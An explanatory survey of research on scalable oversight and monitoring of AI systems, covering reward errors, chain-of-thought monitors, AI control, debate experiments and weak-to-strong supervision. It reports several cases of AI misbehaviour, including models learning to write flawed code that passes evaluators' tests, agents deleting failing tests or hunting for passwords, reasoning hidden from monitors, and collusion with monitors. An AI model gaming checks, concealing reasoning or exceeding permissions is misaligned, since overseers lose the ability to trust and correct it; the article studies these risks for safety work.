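# How frontier labs, safety institutes and academic groups divide oversight and monitoring research

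## Two research aims: supervising training and watching behaviour

Scalable oversight and monitoring are two branches of AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Both concern systems whose work people struggle to check. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to judge a model's work correctly when people cannot judge it well unaided, usually so that they can use those judgements to train the model. Researchers in monitoring look for ways to detect misbehaviour while a model is running, using its inputs, outputs, actions, written reasoning or internal activity. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models work on both, as do a British government institute, a few non-profits and a number of university teams.

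Both branches have become more urgent as developers have moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, such as running commands and editing files. A chatbot's user has one answer to check at a time, but according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an agent's user faces a mass of intermediate steps that arrive faster than anyone can properly review them.

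### How a model learns from a grade

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. Training changes them a little at a time. In the simplest case, people supply a label, the right answer for a given example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the model more likely to produce that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and gets a reward for each, a number meant to represent how good the answer was. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, whether or not those rewards are accurate.

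For some tasks, a computer can work out the reward, for instance by checking a sum. For many others, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices and grade the main model's answers, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that developers ask people for ratings more readily than for worked answers because judging an answer is usually quicker and cheaper than writing one. That advantage shrinks as the answers get longer and harder.

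### A program too long to check

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to write a program that moves its customer records to a new database. The agent returns twenty thousand lines of code, and an engineer has an afternoon to review it. She reads the parts that look important, writes a few tests with ordinary names and dates, and approves the program when they pass. But the program silently drops every record whose date has an unusual format. If her approval were used as a training reward, the model would receive the full reward for a program that loses data.

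A single slip of this kind does little harm to training, but a pattern of slips can do more. Let T be the grade a perfect judge would give and G the grade the model actually gets, so that G = T + E, where E is the judge's error. Training pushes up the average of G, and raising E achieves this as well as raising T. Random errors, such as those an engineer makes when tired, tend to cancel over many examples, and no habit of the model's can raise E. But if the errors are systematic, for example because engineers never test odd dates, a model that can predict them can collect reward from the errors themselves.

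Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* treats this as the hardest case for supervisors, harder than noisy or expensive grades. It compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and can learn to write answers that get high marks while knowing that they are flawed. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because they also get better at predicting what their graders will miss.

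*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether a program is correct, whether a hurried person would approve it, and the automatic substitute for that person's judgement used in training. In a pilot study, the students who checked programs wrote 2.4 simple tests each on average and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the task, and used the full set, 34 tests on average, to measure correctness. Without being instructed to mislead anyone, the model learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the students' own tests, and its code became harder to read. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but it used one small coding model and ten students, who had ten minutes per program, so it doesn't show how common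 the behaviour is in much larger systems.

Systematic error can also come from the material a reviewer relies on. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI of the agents that now write code inside frontier companies. These agents submit their work with an explanation of what they did and why, and human reviewers tend to accept that explanation. Agent-written tests also accumulate in the company's code over months. If the agents all miss the same kind of error, the tests that should catch it will miss it too.

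### Improving the grade, watching the agent

Oversight research tries to ensure that models are graded correctly during training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term "scalable oversight" to Amodei and colleagues, who used it in 2016 for the problem of training AI well with limited human oversight. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using it more specifically for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task.

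Google DeepMind calls its version amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues say the feedback should be as good as a person would give if they understood all the AI system's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect on it. No engineer can reach that standard by reading more carefully, so most proposals bring in AI help. A second model could search the twenty thousand lines and point to the four that discard odd dates. The engineer could then judge those four lines in minutes.

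The second model may also be wrong or misleading. Debate is meant to address this by having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. Weak-to-strong supervision trains a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and relies on the stronger model to learn the intended task despite errors in those labels.

Monitoring covers what the agent does while it works. As it writes the database program, the agent may open files, run commands and connect to live systems. Suppose it lacks a permission it needs and searches a colleague's folder for a password. The finished program may still be flawless, and a grader who sees only the program would give it full marks. A monitor that sees the commands can block the search or alert the engineer. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, lists what effective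 monitoring should detect: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and strategies that nobody sanctioned. A system's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect these things from what it is allowed to see.

There are several places to look. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* names four:

- the agent's actions in the outside world;
- its messages to other agents;
- its activations, the values the network computes as it works, which a small classifier known as an activation probe can scan for suspicious patterns;
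- its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

Current models write much of this reasoning in ordinary language, so a person or another AI system can read it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads the reasoning, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious or potentially harmful. This approach is appealing partly because developers commonly reward only the final result when they train reasoning models, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good than the answer is. The reasoning is still an incomplete record of what the model computes, and Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring it as one layer of safety among several.

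### Four questions that separate the two

Oversight and monitoring differ in when the check happens, what it changes, what it assumes about the model's intentions, and what counts as failure.

Oversight applies mainly during training, when developers choose the tasks the model practises on, while monitoring applies mainly during use, when users choose the tasks. Some monitors can stop an action before it takes effect. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and OpenAI review their internal coding agents after a session has ended, so a warning can arrive when the code is already part of the company's software.

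The two checks also change different things. A training grade changes the model's parameters, and so its behaviour on later tasks, while a monitor's alarm lets people or software respond to an action without changing the model. Shah and colleagues list the main responses as shutting the system down, sending the case for a closer audit, or replacing the suspicious action with a safer one. An engineer who blocks the password search protects her colleague's account, but the same agent may well try again next week.

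Oversight researchers can stay fairly neutral about a model's intentions, because the reward is enough to teach a model an examiner's blind spots even if it has no bad aims. They hope that correct grades will produce a model that pursues what its developers intended. Monitoring has to cover the case in which that hope fails. Shah and colleagues accordingly call training the first line of defence and system-level safeguards such as monitoring the second, and they compare the model to an untrusted insider at a firm. Researchers in AI control, which aims to keep a deployment safe even if its model is misaligned, distrust the model most and test safeguards against one that tries to defeat them.

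This assumption affects how researchers should measure a monitor. Anthropic points out that a monitor's failures may cluster in the episodes where the agent behaves maliciously, because the agent may manipulate the monitor or collude with it. A monitor could then score well on average but fail in those episodes. Much everyday monitoring does not assume a malicious agent, since it also exists to catch honest mistakes.

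Oversight and monitoring also fail in different ways. Oversight fails when bad work reliably earns better grades than good work, but an occasional grading error has little effect over thousands of examples. For a monitor, one miss can be enough if the missed action wipes a live database. Developers can make a monitor more sensitive, but it will then raise more false alarms, each of which takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts a harmless job. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how the developer responds to them. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with a high false-alarm rate may still be useful when it is easy to have the model try again.

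### Where the line blurs

An AI reviewer that reads code and decides whether the agent cheated can be used to supervise training or to watch behaviour in use. Shah and colleagues use one word, "judge", for both the model that supplies rewards in training and the model that raises alarms in use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge used to train a coding model. The developers ran each submission in a separate environment so that the model could not tamper with the tests. When a submission passed, an AI judge examined the code for reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task. Submissions that the judge classed as successful hacks earned zero. The same judge would be a monitor if it read code after release and alerted an engineer.

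*HACKTRACE* (2026) presents a detector meant for both supervising training and monitoring behaviour. Its typical case is an agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the code. The detector learns to recognise the attempt, whether or not it fools the grader, and can supply either a warning or a penalty during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's monitors also watch reinforcement learning runs, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, so timing doesn't settle whether a reviewer is supervising or monitoring. That depends more on whether the verdict feeds into the reward, which makes it supervision, or goes to a response team, which makes it monitoring.

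Using a monitor's verdicts both to train a model and to watch its behaviour carries a risk. Once the verdicts affect the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the penalised behaviour or by carrying it out in a way the monitor misses. Alarms become rarer in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from their number which has happened. Shah and colleagues advise developers, as a general rule, to check a finished model with different techniques from the ones they used to train it.

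The chain of thought is especially vulnerable to training pressure. If the database agent writes that a test keeps failing and that it will delete the test, and its developers penalise that sentence, the model may learn to fix the code, or it may learn to delete the test without saying so. OpenAI researchers have investigated the second possibility in experiments. Korbak and colleagues describe subtler routes to the same result. The parameters that produce the answer also help to produce the reasoning, so training a model to give pleasing answers can also change its reasoning. Developers who use a monitor only to find and repair faulty training tasks may still, over many training runs, end up favouring models whose cheating the monitor misses.

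Korbak and colleagues allow that grading a model's reasoning could teach it to reason more safely and could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. Developers have to weigh these possible benefits against losing the reasoning as a warning sign.

Researchers also use the terms differently. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a UK AISI report, uses "oversight" to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties, which includes audits before release, monitoring, and investigations after an incident. A note adds that this is a weaker notion than scalable oversight, which concerns methods robust enough to train superhuman systems. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" for a method of constraining agents in deployment. Two groups that say they work on oversight may therefore be working on different problems.

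### The groups

Seven groups or kinds of group account for most of the work since 2022, and few have worked on only one of the two aims. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan put debate at the centre of its oversight research. In June 2026 the company also published a roadmap for monitoring its internal agents (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*). The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025 (*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, 2026). The institute does its own research and runs a fund for outside alignment projects.

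Research groups rarely announce when they take up an agenda, so the table gives the years of early publications since 2022. Some of the ideas are older; Irving and colleagues, for example, proposed debate in 2018.

| Group | Kind of body | Main agenda | Taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| University teams | Academic research groups | Experiments on debate | 2022 |
| Anthropic | Company | Scalable oversight, with monitoring of its own models | 2022 |
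| OpenAI | Company | Weak-to-strong supervision, later monitoring of reasoning and agents | 2023; monitoring 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Company laboratory | Amplified oversight, chiefly debate, with monitoring | 2023 |
| Redwood Research | Non-profit | AI control | 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Monitorability and AI control | 2025 |
| METR | Non-profit | Independent evaluation of frontier models, extended to monitoring | 2025 |

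## University experiments on debate

Debate began at a company. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it while working at OpenAI, and university teams later ran many of the experiments that tested it. The idea is that a person who cannot judge an answer alone may still be able to judge an argument about it, provided that somebody has a strong incentive to point out the flaws. The game has five steps:

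1. Two AI systems, typically copies of the same model, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The two take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so training makes each system better at winning.

People could not judge every debate in a long training run, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model to imitate the judge. After training, users need only the answer an agent gives before the debate begins.

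"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would involve many considerations, but each debater picks the objection that matters most, so the judge has a single line of argument to follow. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honest answers win more debates and training favours honesty, but otherwise training favours whichever falsehoods the judge cannot detect.

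A mathematical example shows why such a short exchange might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a billion. Checking her total directly would mean testing every number. In a debate, she must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fast computations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answer can settle problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a smaller class.

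The proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never makes mistakes on the small steps. People do make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues worried that a judge might side with whoever said what she already believed. Their experiment avoided the problem by using an image classifier as the judge, which received only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit announced in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Giving the debaters more knowledge than the judge stood in for greater intelligence, and most of the university studies borrowed this design.

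### Short debates beside an open book

The early tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), from New York University (NYU), used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for one right and one wrong answer to each question and picked supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always look at the story, and in some rounds they also saw the quotations, either alone or with the arguments. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments brought no clear further gain.

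Neither writer had responded to the other's argument, so rebuttals might have helped. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. These judges got 74.8% of questions right without arguments and 72.2% right after reading both rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The arguments still showed no benefit when judges had stronger incentives to abstain if unsure.

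In both experiments the judges could read the story, and even a quick look was enough to answer most questions. The arguments therefore added little, and half of them supported a wrong answer.

### Taking the story away

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, also at NYU, hid the story from the judge. The debaters could read all of it and show the judge short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to end the debate. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates on the university's debate team.

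The researchers introduced a comparison called consultancy to find out what the opponent contributed. The judge talks to one adviser, who defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half, without knowing which is which. The adviser gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge receives as much text as in a debate. Consultancy is a deliberately harsh model of RLHF. It represents the case in which an AI has learned to persuade raters instead of informing them, whereas a real assistant would probably be right more than half the time.

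Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers also scored each judge by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who put 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.25, while one who guessed 50–50 at the start would score −1. Human debate averaged −0.89 and human consultancy averaged −1.24, so consultancy judges did worse on average than if they had guessed 50–50 at the start. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team added consultancy in June 2023, four months after data collection began, and the mix of participants changed over time.

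The advantage disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 lied badly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose the lie. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but judges were right in 87% of the sessions in which GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, more often than when it defended a right one.

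Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear benefit from AI debaters. Their team, led from University College London with members at Anthropic and Redwood Research, used the same kind of hidden story and a stronger version of GPT-4. For every speech the model wrote 16 drafts, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers compared both forms of help with judges who saw only the question and the two answers:

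| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of AI judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. An oversight method has to keep working as models improve, and of the two, only debate did so in this setting.

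The result depends on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. Their debaters had also been trained in ways that encourage honesty, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that habitually deceive.

### Training a model to win

Choosing the best of 16 drafts puts only mild pressure on a judge's weaknesses, while training puts much more. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested training at NYU with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

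The model debated copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge. On each of its turns, the side being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers ran the rest of the debate from each one. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in that side, regardless of which answer was correct, and training favoured the speech with the higher reward. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. Over training, the model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

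After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in its first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different AI judge. This link was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had learned the quirks of the training judge.

Arnesen and colleagues also built fairer versions of consultancy. In the ordinary version, the judge was right 68% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72% when they ran one consultancy for each answer and combined the two verdicts. It rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, although neither consultant had seen the other's. Full debate reached 77%. Most of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. Refutation, the mechanism behind the 2018 proposal,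 made little visible difference, and one-round debates, which leave no room for a reply, gave equally accurate verdicts.

### Judges who already have a view

Many judges would have a reason to favour one answer to a political or medical question, unlike readers of an unfamiliar science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a study led from the University of California, Los Angeles, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims before and after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

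Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Debate raised their accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. The sceptical judges improved with both methods, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not statistically significant.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with a much stronger debater, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The team, based mainly in Argentina, chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters' advantage over the 507 human judges was greater knowledge of the topic, not access to a hidden text. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate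 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain.

That is a real improvement, but the judges were choosing between two statements, so random guessing would have scored 50%. The researchers also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to a related question. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they count as transfer, though the change was far from statistically significant. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote did better, reaching 65.3%.

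AI judges responded less predictably. In one comparison, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Both models started with far more correct answers than the people did, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn.

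A debater who understands human judges could also try to exploit them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University wrote AI debates about detective stories, then altered one side's style without changing the evidence (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). The altered speeches used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that was hard to disregard. Across 369 judges, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

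Two features of the design probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in a live debate. The researchers kept only altered debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the trick. The study shows that having an opponent does not by itself protect a judge, but not whether an opponent trained to attack manipulation would.

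### Why the results disagree

The studies differ most in what the judge could see. When the story was hidden, the debaters were the judge's only source of evidence, and two debaters with opposing aims revealed more than a single one did. That advantage disappeared when the judge could read the story. Google DeepMind's 2024 tests with AI judges fit the same pattern, with weak or no gains when the judge could see the whole problem.

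Hiding information from a judge is an imperfect way to simulate a system that is more intelligent than the judge. A person checking a long program can open every file but has difficulty understanding what she reads. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), who worked outside the universities, studied this harder case with recent models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model that could see everything decided whether the solution was correct. Their baseline was also less adversarial than ordinary consultancy, because no model had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

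Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In those pairings, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without becoming much more likely to reject good ones. This kind of improvement is more valuable for training, because a wrongly approved solution earns a reward. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the two conditions plausibly explain why debate helps some judges and not others.

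The debaters' skill matters too. In the 2023 NYU experiment, human judges gave GPT-4 an average of 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to use important evidence.

It is less clear whether longer exchanges help. Judges in that experiment sometimes went wrong because they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Yet in Khan and colleagues' study, letting the judge ask questions between rounds did not improve accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique did as well as a critique followed by rebuttals. Rebuttals may still matter during training, when the prospect of being rebutted could discourage a model from making false claims. Neither study trained its debaters,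 so neither could test this.

### Machines that judge machines

If debate is to supply rewards for a large training run, AI systems will have to judge most of the debates. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseen system and its overseer grows. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary: debate, a social deduction game with a hidden killer, a search for sabotage planted in computer code, and a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from a company.

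The researchers rated every model with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability. In debate, more capable models made better judges but were no better at misleading a judge. In the sabotage game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable models produced working sabotage more often.

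Engels and colleagues used the ratings to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain succeeds only if every link does, so three links that each succeed 90% of the time succeed together 73% of the time. With the best number of links and a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other games. Debate's lead comes mostly from the scoring, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. The models were also instructed to play villains, and may have behaved differently from a model that is actually deceptive.

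A different weakness appears when the judge and the system it grades make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), led from Tübingen in Germany, introduces a measure of this overlap. It starts from (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement). Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce, and 1 means complete overlap. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

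The researchers then had nine models grade the answers of many others without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them (the average correlation was 0.84). Part of this correlation reflected real quality, since good models tend to resemble one another, but a clear link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

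Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They studied single answers, not debates, but the finding suggests a problem for debate, which usually pits a model against a copy of itself. If both copies and the judge share a false belief, it is likely to go unchallenged. A judge from a different developer would help only to the extent that its errors differ from the debaters' errors.

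### What a university could afford

Human judges cost little compared with training a large model. Liu and colleagues paid each of their 400 original participants $4.50, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict, or at most $2,000 in total. University teams could also afford careful baselines. The side-by-side version of consultancy required no extra training because it only rearranged speeches the model could already produce, and it changed how debate's advantage was interpreted. Larger human studies did need outside funding. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time and were funded by Anthropic, among others.

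Universities lacked a frontier model they could train. Arnesen and colleagues used a small open model and trained only a compact set of added parameters to save memory. They tuned their judge through OpenAI's commercial service, using credits from the company. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to be deceptive because the developers of many of these models did not allow outsiders to retrain them to deceive. Carro and colleagues used a far stronger debater but also relied on instructions.

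Most university evidence concerns models told to debate, rather than models trained to win debates as in the 2018 proposal. Two 2026 studies that Carro and colleagues cite begin to test such training. Wells and colleagues used a weaker AI judge to train debaters on mathematical problems. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training produced less reward hacking than standard training on an AI system's feedback.

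## Weak-to-strong supervision, from OpenAI to Anthropic

Weak-to-strong supervision works with a judge's flawed verdicts, whereas debate tries to improve them. OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the idea in December 2023 in its first publication, five months before the company dissolved the team. In 2026 Anthropic gave the same problem to a group of AI agents, in a study co-written by two of the original researchers, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

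### A team with a four-year deadline

OpenAI set up the team on 5 July 2023 under Leike, its head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of getting AI systems that are much more intelligent than people to follow human intent. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. On AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027.

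The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. People would still have to train that first system correctly, including on tasks they could not judge well. OpenAI proposed to do this through scalable oversight and through research on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot.

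The December 2023 paper belonged to the second line. OpenAI released the paper's code and launched a $10 million grants programme with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. Topics included weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight and whether a model's chain of thought reflects how it reached its answer.

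Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's resignation on 17 May. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) reported that the company said it had moved them into its broader research arm.

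Leike said publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to the promised 20%. About six people familiar with its work told him anonymously that it got far less through the company's quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. A later investigation by the *New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

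The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it in the final year. On the last reading, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team before any later allocation. The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had lacked computing power from the start.

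### A small model in the teacher's place

No one can yet test directly whether people could supervise a model far more capable than they are at everything. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore moved the whole problem down a level. A small model took the place of the human supervisor, and a much larger one took the place of the superhuman system. The experiment has four steps:

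1. Researchers fine-tune a small model on the correct answers to half of a dataset. Fine-tuning means giving a model further training after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of text. This small model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels the other half of the dataset, making mistakes as it goes.
3. Researchers fine-tune a large model on those labels. This is the strong student.
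4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

A student that copied its supervisor would score no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a pretrained model has already learned a great deal. A model that can write complicated code, for example, probably has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The labels would then only have to indicate which task to perform, and even flawed labels might do that.

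They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. The student has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

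The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, converted from 22 text datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a sentence. The second was finding the best next move in a chess puzzle. The third was predicting which of two answers a person had preferred, using OpenAI's ChatGPT data. Reward models do this job in RLHF, so the third task comes closest to the supervision that developers need.

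| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Most useful addition | Effect on PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Confidence loss | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 when the gap is small | Training through intermediate models | Higher, especially for large students |
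| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations, without labels | Roughly 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

In nearly every setting, the student outperformed the model that taught it. But plain fine-tuning worked least well on the preference data, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

### Letting the student disagree

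In plain fine-tuning, the training target for each example is the supervisor's label. The confidence loss mixes that label with the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% probability of being true, while the student leans towards "true", which counts as 1. Under plain fine-tuning the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student towards "false". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training strengthens the student's disagreement with the supervisor. Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so the student learned from the supervisor before relying more on itself.

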